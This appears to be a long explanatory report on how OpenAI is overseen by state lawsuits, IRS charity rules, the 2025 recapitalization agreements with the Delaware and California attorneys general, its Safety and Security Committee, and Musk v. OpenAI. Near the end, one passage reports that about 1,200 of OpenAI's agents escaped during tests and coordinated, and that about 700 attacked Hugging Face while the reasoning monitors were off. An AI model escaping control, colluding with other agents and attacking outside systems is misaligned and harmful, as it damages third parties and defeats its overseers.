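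State governments are better placed to sue, since they do not have to show that they lost money. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed the request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but he did not say the lawsuit was the reason.

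## Tax rules for charities that control AI companies

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, also oversees the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation pays no federal income tax because it qualifies as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and the IRS can withdraw the exemption if the Foundation stops meeting the conditions. The company that makes ChatGPT is not exempt and owes corporate tax on any profits.

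### What section 501(c)(3) requires

A charity must pass two tests to be tax-exempt. A federal appeals court applied both to a Texas hospital group in *St. David’s Health Care System versus United States of America* (Garza, 2003). Under the organizational test, a charity's founding documents must limit it to charitable purposes. Under the operational test, it must engage primarily in activities that serve those purposes, keep its earnings from going to insiders, and do little lobbying. Although the statute uses the word "exclusively", courts allow an insubstantial amount of other activity. A charity loses its exemption if it has even one substantial purpose that is not charitable, however much good it does otherwise.

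Private inurement occurs when insiders, such as founders or directors, take a share of a charity's earnings, and the law forbids it even in small amounts. Private benefit can go to anyone, and the law allows it if it is incidental to the charitable purpose. The Tax Court explained the difference in *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989). The academy had grown out of a Republican Party training program, and its graduates went to work for Republican campaigns. Although education is a charitable purpose and no insider had taken any money, the court denied the academy a tax exemption because it gave Republican candidates and organizations a substantial private benefit.

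It would be inurement if the OpenAI Foundation sold shares cheaply to one of its directors, while giving up control of the company as a favour to outside investors would raise a private benefit problem.

### When a charity goes into business with investors

Investors in a charity's business hope to benefit from it, so the IRS and the courts needed a way to tell when the benefit is too large. They developed one in the 1990s, when nonprofit hospitals were putting their facilities into joint ventures with for-profit chains.

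In Revenue Ruling 98-15, the IRS compared two hypothetical hospital ventures, each between a charity and a for-profit partner. Both charities received their fair share of the profits and spent it on health grants. In the venture that the IRS approved, the charity chose three of the five board members, according to the IRS's *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*. The governing documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an unrelated firm managed the hospital. FindLaw's *IRS Issues Ruling Setting Standards for Hospital Joint Ventures* explains that in the other venture, the partners had equal representation on the board and an affiliate of the for-profit partner was the manager. The charity could veto budgets, unusually large contracts and the choice of key executives, but it could not use a veto to start a service such as a free clinic. Reed Smith (1998) notes that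 the IRS did not consider these veto powers sufficient.

The Tax Court took the same approach in 1999 to Redlands Surgical Services, a nonprofit with a 46% profits interest in a surgery center and half the seats on the center's board. The court found that the nonprofit had "ceded effective control" to its for-profit partners, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *IRS Wins Redlands Case* (1999). Those partners had no obligation to put charity ahead of profit, so the nonprofit could not be sure that the center would serve the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

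St. David's was a closer case. In 1996 it put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a national chain. St. David's held 45.9% of the partnership and could remove its chief executive, according to Mondaq, but HCA appointed half the board. The IRS revoked the charity's tax exemption in 2000. St. David's replied that the hospitals treated everyone, whether or not they could pay.

Garza accepted that the hospitals did important charitable work, but did not think that settled the matter. St. David's had put all its facilities into the partnership, so the partnership's activities counted as its own. Those activities could serve both the public and HCA's profits, and Garza looked at who controlled the partnership to decide whether the second purpose was substantial. A court presumes that a venture mainly serves the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control, and that it substantially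 serves the for-profit partner if that partner has "formal or effective control". Garza sent the case back for trial, and in 2004 a jury decided that St. David's could keep its exemption.

Effective control depends partly on whether a charity can use its rights without seriously harming itself. St. David's had an option to dissolve its partnership with HCA, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) points out that doing so would have barred both partners from competing in Austin for two years. The bar would have destroyed St. David's, which operated only in Austin, but barely inconvenienced HCA.

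The ruling and the two cases suggest that a charity is fairly safe if:

- it chooses a majority of the venture's board
- the governing documents put its purpose ahead of profit, and its partners cannot rewrite them
- it could realistically use its powers against its partners' wishes
- its partners receive no more than a fair return.

The OpenAI Foundation owns only about 26% of the company, a far smaller share than either hospital charity held in its venture, but it appoints the whole board, so it easily meets the first condition. It is less clear that it meets the second. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the charity reported that its subsidiaries' governing documents had to give "priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". Not For Private Gain objected in May 2025 that directors of a public benefit corporation have no default duty to put the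 mission ahead of profit. The company's charter now imposes that duty for safety and security decisions, but on other matters, such as what to charge for ChatGPT, the directors may balance the mission against profit.

OpenAI has a good technical defence. The hospital ventures were partnerships, and tax law treats a partnership's activities as its partners' own. But tax law ordinarily treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders, so the company's activities are not automatically the Foundation's. The IRS could try to show that the Foundation runs the company so closely that the two are not really separate, but that would penalize the Foundation for the close supervision its mission seems to require.

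### Penalties and taxes short of revocation

Until 1996, when an insider took too much from a charity, the IRS could do little except revoke the charity's exemption. Section 4958 now lets it tax the insider for an excess-benefit transaction, in which a person with substantial influence over a public charity receives more than they give in return. Suppose a charity pays $500 million for a director's start-up that is worth $300 million. The director must return the extra $200 million and pay a 25% tax on it, or $50 million. If she does not return the money in time, she owes another 200%, or $400 million. Fellow directors who knowingly approved the deal owe 10%, but the law caps this tax at $20,000 for the whole transaction, which would be unlikely to deter anyone on OpenAI's board.

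If the company bought the start-up instead, section 4958 would still apply as long as the Foundation controlled the company. The regulations define control as holding more than half of a company's stock by vote or value. The Foundation holds far less than half by value, so whether it controls the company would depend on how a court counted the votes of the special share that lets it choose the board.

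A charity also pays tax on unrelated business income, which is profit from a business it regularly carries on that contributes to its purpose only by raising money. The rate is normally 21%, the same as for a company. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* describes how broadly charities interpret "related" income, and says that OpenAI's old structure let the charity treat sales of ChatGPT as part of its mission. Whether income is related matters less now that the business is a corporation, because the company pays its own tax and its dividends to the Foundation are generally exempt as passive income. OpenAI reported no unrelated business income for 2024.

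### Public charity or private foundation

Section 501(c)(3) organizations are private foundations unless they qualify as public charities. Hospitals and universities qualify because of what they do, and many others qualify because they get enough of their support from the public. Private foundations usually depend on one or a few rich donors, who might use the foundation to keep control of a family business, so Congress imposed much stricter rules on these foundations.

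Section 4941 bans most dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, including large donors, even at a fair price. It allows reasonable pay for necessary work. If OpenAI's nonprofit had been a private foundation in 2025, the ban would have applied to Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid, because he had been one of its largest donors. Private foundations must also distribute about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so if it were a private foundation, it would have to give away roughly $8 billion a year. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, when it had far less.

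Under Section 4943's limit on excess business holdings, a private foundation and its insiders may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company, according to IRS guidance reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundation*.

If a private foundation held 26% of a company worth $100 billion, and every share had one vote, it would exceed the 20% limit by 6 percentage points and have to dispose of $6 billion of stock. If it failed to do so in time, it would owe a tax of 10% of the excess, or $600 million, and eventually 200%, or $12 billion.

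Now suppose that the foundation also has a special share that elects all ten of the company's directors. The regulations measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, so the foundation's share of the vote is:

$$\frac{10\text{ directors elected by its class}}{10\text{ directors in total}} \times 100\%\text{ of that class} = 100\%$$

A private foundation in the OpenAI Foundation's position could not comply by selling 6% of the company, because it would still have 100% of the vote. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. To comply, a private foundation would have to give up the right to elect at least eight of the ten directors. It could keep the entire 26% as non-voting stock, provided its insiders did not hold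 too many votes themselves. A foundation devoted to AI safety could therefore keep its financial stake but would have to give up control of the company.

There are exceptions, but OpenAI would struggle to use them. Congress created one for Newman's Own, a food company that gives its profits to charity. Eldar and Ørberg explain that this exception requires the foundation to own all the company's voting rights and receive all its net operating income. OpenAI's other investors would not accept that. Another exception lets a private foundation control a business that is substantially related to its purpose. To use it, OpenAI would have to show that selling AI products directly advances its mission, in addition to funding it.

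The OpenAI Foundation avoids all this because it is a public charity, despite its name. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why it still qualified after the 2025 recapitalization. The usual test is whether at least a third of a charity's support over five years came from the public. OpenAI reported total support of $8,868,826 for 2020 to 2024, of which $7,693,730 was public:

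$$\frac{\$7{,}693{,}730}{\$8{,}868{,}826} \approx 86.75\%$$

A charity with $167 billion in assets thus keeps its classification because of less than $8 million in gifts. The test excludes the value of its assets and any gains from selling them, but it counts dividends as non-public support. On the same five-year figures, the Foundation could receive about $14 million in dividends before its public support fell below a third. Because it holds a 26% stake, it would reach that point if the company paid about $55 million in total dividends, around a ten-thousandth of the company's value at the end of 2025. Under a more flexible test, the threshold is 10%, and the Foundation would reach it if total dividends were about $260 million. The Foundation therefore has a strong tax reason to pay for its grants by selling shares instead of collecting dividends.

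### Directors, staff and Microsoft

In the joint venture that the IRS approved in 1998, the charity's appointees had to be community leaders without business ties of their own, according to Quimbee's *Revenue Ruling 98-15*. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In 2024, OpenAI classed eight of the charity's nine directors as independent. The charity paid none of the nine, but related companies paid them all, from about $53,000 for Zico Kolter to $144,000 for Lawrence Summers. Those fees are unlikely to count as excessive. The overlap between the boards matters more, because it suggests that the charity may lack effective control of the company.

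Staff equity raises a similar problem. A charity's business may pay its employees well, and most engineers have too little influence over the Foundation for section 4958 to cover them. A fair grant of equity does not become an excess benefit just because the company later succeeds. Three people listed on the 2024 return held profits interests, which are claims on a business's future growth and were worth nothing when granted. But equity gives staff a reason to resist the charity. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) observe in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the employees' threat to quit over Sam Altman's firing might have meant more if they had not had a financial interest in a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. A court would probably not treat this pressure as control by a private party, even though it helped reverse the board's decision.

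Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% is much smaller than HCA's 54.1% of the Austin partnership, and Microsoft does not choose any of the directors. Its profits are probably incidental if it paid a fair price and the Foundation is really in control. They would be harder to defend if the charity had accepted too little for its old right to all profits above the investors' caps.

### What the IRS can do

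The IRS can audit a charity, tax its insiders and revoke its exemption, but it rarely uses these powers against large charities over how they run a business. In 2013 it examined about 0.7% of charities' returns. In the first half of 2025 it lost around a quarter of its staff. Most revocations happen automatically when an organization fails to file for three years in a row, and involve no judgment about its conduct. The IRS announced about 275,000 such revocations in June 2011 alone.

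Revocations for giving up control are far less common, and they are slow. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017) revoked, effective February 2011, the exemption of a nonprofit that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator. St. David's fought its revocation for four years and won. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that the IRS can in practice judge whether a subsidiary serves its parent's mission. An AI developer would be harder to judge than a hospital. Experts told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was ripe for IRS scrutiny. Audits are confidential, so the public would not normally know about one, and outsiders generally cannot sue to make the IRS act.

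Revocation can also punish the wrong party. Suppose the Foundation lost its exemption for letting investors take too much, and then sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing. It would owe about $2.1 billion in federal tax, money it could otherwise have spent on safety research. The investors would keep their gains, and the company's tax bill would not change. Section 4958 was meant to solve this problem, but it applies only to people with substantial influence over the charity, which an outside investor like Microsoft probably lacks.

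The IRS can also negotiate a closing agreement that lets a charity keep its tax exemption in return for making changes. For example, it could ask the Foundation to appoint more directors who have no role at the company. This change would do more for the mission than a tax bill. But closing agreements are usually confidential too, so outsiders could not check whether the Foundation was complying.

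## The attorneys general and OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California both agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for a list of commitments. The IRS could strike the same kind of bargain in a closing agreement, but less openly. The deal the attorneys general accepted was very different from the one OpenAI had first proposed.

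### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company. She hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a new PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science, but it would have no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled anything dangerous.

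OpenAI's main reason for the recapitalization was that investors preferred conventional shares. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI said that many investors had turned down its recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change its structure in the near term.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* answered that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is not [OpenAI's] mission." On this view, OpenAI's need for capital to keep competing does not by itself justify giving up control.

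On May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general's offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI would still convert the business to a PBC and remove the caps on investors' profits. The new plan did not resolve Not For Private Gain's objection that a PBC's directors have no default duty to put the mission first, though the final agreements partly addressed it.

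OpenAI gave California formal notice of the revised deal on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, and Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, when the recapitalization closed.

### What the Foundation received

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. Fortune put Microsoft's 27% at around $135 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. According to OpenAI, it pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. The price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year:

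$$10^{1/15} - 1 \approx 16.6\%$$

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares these terms with the earlier structure and the first plan. The table gives the main differences.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity (as of 2023), plus all profits above investors' caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, plus the warrant |
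| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the directors and can halt releases |
| Where the mission outranks profit | Everywhere | Nowhere | In safety and security decisions |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No provision | No special right for the nonprofit |

The last row matters because Microsoft's license used to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), which meant the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize it at all. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that an expert panel judges to be AGI.

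### Was it a fair price?

In February 2025, Elon Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Under the terms reportedly being discussed at the time, the nonprofit would have given up control and received a stake worth about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. Even if the bid was a sham, as OpenAI maintained, it must have made $30 billion much harder to defend as a fair price.

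The Foundation's October stake was worth about a third more than Musk's offer, partly because the company had grown. In early 2025 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion, so the offer equaled about 29% of the company's value at the time, slightly more than the 26% the Foundation eventually got. But Musk's group wanted control in return, whereas the recapitalization let the Foundation keep the right to choose the board.

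It is harder to judge what the Foundation should have received for its old right to profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain took no position on whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had not published the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant. Jennings's announcement gave no figures from Moelis either.

To illustrate the exchange with invented numbers, suppose the capped claims totaled $2 trillion and the nonprofit held 2% of them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old structure, but would now receive $260 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $8 trillion under the old structure, but would now receive $2.6 trillion plus the value of the warrant. The exchange therefore leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is merely successful, but probably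 worse off if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

The warrant restores some of that lost claim, but Not For Private Gain warns that it could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. Its 15-year horizon gives the Foundation little reason to rush any particular release. But the warrant pays nothing if the company merely does well, which makes large gambles somewhat more attractive to the Foundation, even though its job includes preventing them.

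### California's memorandum

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, as long as it holds Class N stock.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the proportion of the remaining votes needed is:

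$$\frac{66.7\%}{100\% - 26\%} \approx 90\%$$

Microsoft alone could then block a director's removal by siding with the Foundation. But the Foundation has good tax reasons to sell shares to pay for its grants. If its stake fell to 10%, the other shareholders would need only about 74% of their own votes to remove a director. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so investors would find it easier to remove a cautious director than to install a reckless one.

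The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change its mission
- merge, or sell a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some shares used in acquisitions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These vetoes directly protect the company's structure, not the public. None of them would stop the company from signing a contract with a reckless customer or lobbying against regulation.

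The memorandum's most unusual clause says the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and forbid them to consider shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter limit a board's powers, so the charter can legitimately override the duty to balance.

In the example of the six-month delay, the board of a normal PBC could weigh the $2 billion in lost profit against the danger. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count it as a loss to shareholders, but they could count it as a loss to the mission, because OpenAI has long argued that it has to earn and raise enormous sums to keep up with less careful rivals. A board that accepts this argument can still consider most of the shareholders' interests by treating them as part of the mission.

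The clause also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition that petitioned Bonta, point out that the company's charter does not define the phrase. The phrase clearly covers a decision to release a dangerous model, but it might not cover a decision to cut the budget of the team that tests the model.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require the company to take precautions, including halting a release, even if the model's risks are within the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

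The committee's other powers are harder to determine because the documents that grant them are not public. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 resolution that gave the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", and to a contract that gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy of the contract.

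If the committee needs researchers, models or computing tools, the company must provide what the Foundation reasonably requires, free of charge. If the company and the Foundation disagree about how much is required, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, this is a stronger position than that of Anthropic's trustees, who can request information but have no comparable claim on Anthropic's staff.

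### How the state keeps watch

Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires of a PBC.

The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. He cannot veto it, so if he objects, he has three weeks to negotiate or go to court. That is a short time to respond to a transaction that OpenAI's lawyers may have spent a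 year preparing.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Delaware's terms are nearly the same. Jennings secured the same mission-only rule, the same committee with the same power to halt releases, and similar access to the company's technology and staff. According to the comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026), Delaware's statement lacks the commitments about keeping the headquarters in California.

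Delaware and California worded a requirement about directors differently, and the difference turned out to matter. Delaware's announcement required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. California's memorandum required that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. The natural reading of California's wording is that someone already on both boards would leave the company's.

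### How strong are the agreements?

The memorandum contains no promise that the Foundation will keep its Class N stock. The Foundation's directors may give it up, and most of the protections last only as long as the Foundation holds it. The directors would have to justify giving it up under charity law, and would almost certainly have to give notice first, because doing so would change who controls the company.

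The overlap between the boards is a more immediate weakness. A director who wants the company to release a model is unlikely to vote, as a Foundation director, to remove herself from the company's board for it. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the duties owed to each board, which the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Transformer wrote that the restructuring changed little, with a nonprofit still technically in control and two virtually identical boards.

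Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who worries about guardians harming investors, argued in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the ones who fired Sam Altman in 2023. He did not expect the present directors to do anything drastic, but thought a structure meant to last for decades should not depend on who the directors are. Critics of the overlap have the opposite concern, but both could be right, since the Foundation has a great deal of power and its current directors have little reason to use it.

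According to the memorandum, California's attorney general also relied solely on OpenAI's information and representations, and he promised not to object only if the company left out nothing material. He reserved all his rights, so he could return to court if the information proved false. By then, though, the deal would be very hard to unwind, because employees and investors have been trading and valuing their shares on the new terms. Members of the public cannot sue under the memorandum.

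The best defence of the agreements is that they improve on the plan they replaced. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*) that they are stronger than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain reached a similar view, although it still argued that the restructuring was contrary to the charity's mission. It also said the attorneys general might watch OpenAI more closely than before, since they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

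That defence is persuasive but incomplete. Without the attorneys general, the nonprofit would probably have become a rich grant-maker with no say over what OpenAI released. But the first plan is a low standard for comparison. Relative to the 2019 structure, the nonprofit lost its general control over the business, its claim on the largest profits and its right to govern artificial general intelligence.

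### The first year

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, the only detailed public account of the committee at work, indicates that it has done more than approve whatever it was shown. Not For Private Gain quotes him recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted or whether they came before or after the recapitalization.

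The harder test was the July attack by OpenAI's escaped agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Staff had linked suspicious activity to OpenAI's cybersecurity tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

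The power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The committee's wider authority over model development presumably covered the tests, but the committee could have used it only if someone had told it about the warnings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. The company has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. When Musk's lawyers asked about safety staff, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that it is the company that "ensures safety". His description of where the researchers work is accurate enough, but the agreements gave the Foundation a supervisory job that it cannot do well by making grants.

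OpenAI reports that after the incident it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, and held back certain larger runs until late August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company was expanding its safety tests because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger safeguards, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach that critical level. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

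The agreements were meant to encourage decisions like these, but it is hard to credit the agreements here because OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure and its managers had commercial and legal reasons to be careful. The committee is not publicly known to have ordered a halt to any release.

### Compliance and new directors

In July the Foundation appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline for a second independent director, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, to its own board only.

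That brought the number of directors who serve only the Foundation to two out of eleven. It satisfied Delaware's requirement as announced. It is debatable whether it satisfied California's, because Christiano was not a "current" director when the parties signed, and everyone who sat on both boards then apparently still did. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement, and Bonta is not known to have objected. Christiano probably knows far more about the dangers of AI than the colleague he would otherwise have replaced, so the public may have gained from the looser reading. But a transfer would have reduced the overlap between the boards by one more person.

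The *Report Card* is harsher about conflicts of interest. It points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in Cerebras. Such a contract can be fair if the directors with stakes stay out of the decision. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies, so outsiders cannot easily check.

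The *Report Card* counts the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among the safety teams OpenAI has dissolved. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but the company maintains that it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission by September, shortly before it was due. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain what counts as a safety decision and when the committee had intervened, because much of the agreements' value depends on both.

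In 2026, Bonta's office told Aguilar and Bracy's coalition that it was still investigating OpenAI, and in September it announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, covers a separate investigation by 42 state attorneys general into users' safety, data and the protection of children. That investigation is unrelated to the recapitalization.

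### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The company said going public "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The company could sell ordinary shares to the public while the Foundation kept its Class N stock, much as Anthropic listed with its trust in place. But new investors might want different terms, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has urged the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks.

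Fried told Gioino that if the structure depressed OpenAI's price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreements. If investors would pay 10% more for OpenAI without the Foundation's control, removing that control would add about $85 billion to the company's value. With its original 26% stake, the Foundation would gain about $22 billion of that and the other shareholders about $63 billion. The Foundation's directors could present its gain as a windfall for charity, and the attorneys general would have to decide whether it was enough.

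No such request was publicly known by early December 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain reported no known amendment to the company's charter since the recapitalization and no known event that would have required the 21 days' notice.

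## Musk v. OpenAI

While the attorneys general were negotiating with OpenAI, Elon Musk was asking a federal court in California to reverse OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure. He had co-founded the charity and was one of its largest donors, and he accused its leaders of using his gifts to build a private business. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and the court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

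### What happened between 2015 and 2023

In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of which both sides accepted, in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 because they thought "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence. They agreed that the nonprofit would own the technology and use it for the good of the world.

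Musk gave about $38 million, nearly 30% of the charity's donations. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. A March 2025 order put his donations at more than $44 million, but the $38 million figure comes from a later order, which the judge wrote after the parties had exchanged evidence.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for developing artificial general intelligence. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow", while the other three leaned towards adding a for-profit affiliate. In September he told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. He wrote that without a firm commitment he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for a start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman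 sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the case, were less reassuring. After a meeting with Musk that November, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

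Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent. Altman sent him a term sheet for a for-profit subsidiary that August and a draft announcement the following March, and Musk replied to neither. OpenAI announced the subsidiary on March 11, 2019, and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to it. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or about the details of the cap on investors' profits.

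Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Each deal limited what it could take out, but the last limit was to start at $60 billion and rise by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases it would have reached:

$$\$60\text{ billion} \times 1.2^{10} \approx \$372\text{ billion}$$

### From the first complaint to the refusal of an injunction

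Musk first sued in a state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024, mainly over an alleged founding agreement. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. By then the complaint contained 26 claims, including several under antitrust law.

He also asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued. She refused in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails. She found them suggestive, but there was also evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chances of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up", which was not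 enough for an injunction. However, she agreed that a conversion paid for with tax-subsidized donations would cause irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial.

The same order dismissed a claim by Musk and Zilis that OpenAI's leaders engaged in self-dealing, because neither plaintiff was still a member, director or officer of the charity and the attorney general had not authorized them to sue. Courts are fairly good at judging conflicts of interest, so the early dismissal removed one of the case's more manageable questions.

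Gonzalez Rogers then divided the lawsuit into two phases. The first covered the founders' promises and the charity's assets, and the second covered the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

### Standing and the summary judgment ruling

OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the parties have no real dispute about the important facts. On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on all four remaining first-phase claims against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud.

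OpenAI first argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, but the judge held that Musk could. California courts follow the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law. Its 1959 version did not let the settlor, the person who creates a trust, sue to enforce it, but its 2012 version does. The judge added that Musk had a special interest because he had kept a right to give advice and had some evidence of conditions on his gifts. She also applied California's list of who may sue, although OpenAI was chartered in Delaware, because its assets and main activities were in California.

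OpenAI then pointed out that much of Musk's money had come through donor-advised funds rather than directly from him. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, while the donor recommends where to send it. OpenAI said Musk had given up his interest in the money in exchange for a tax deduction. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the sponsors had followed Musk's recommendations and a contrary rule would leave donors unable to enforce a large share of charitable gifts.

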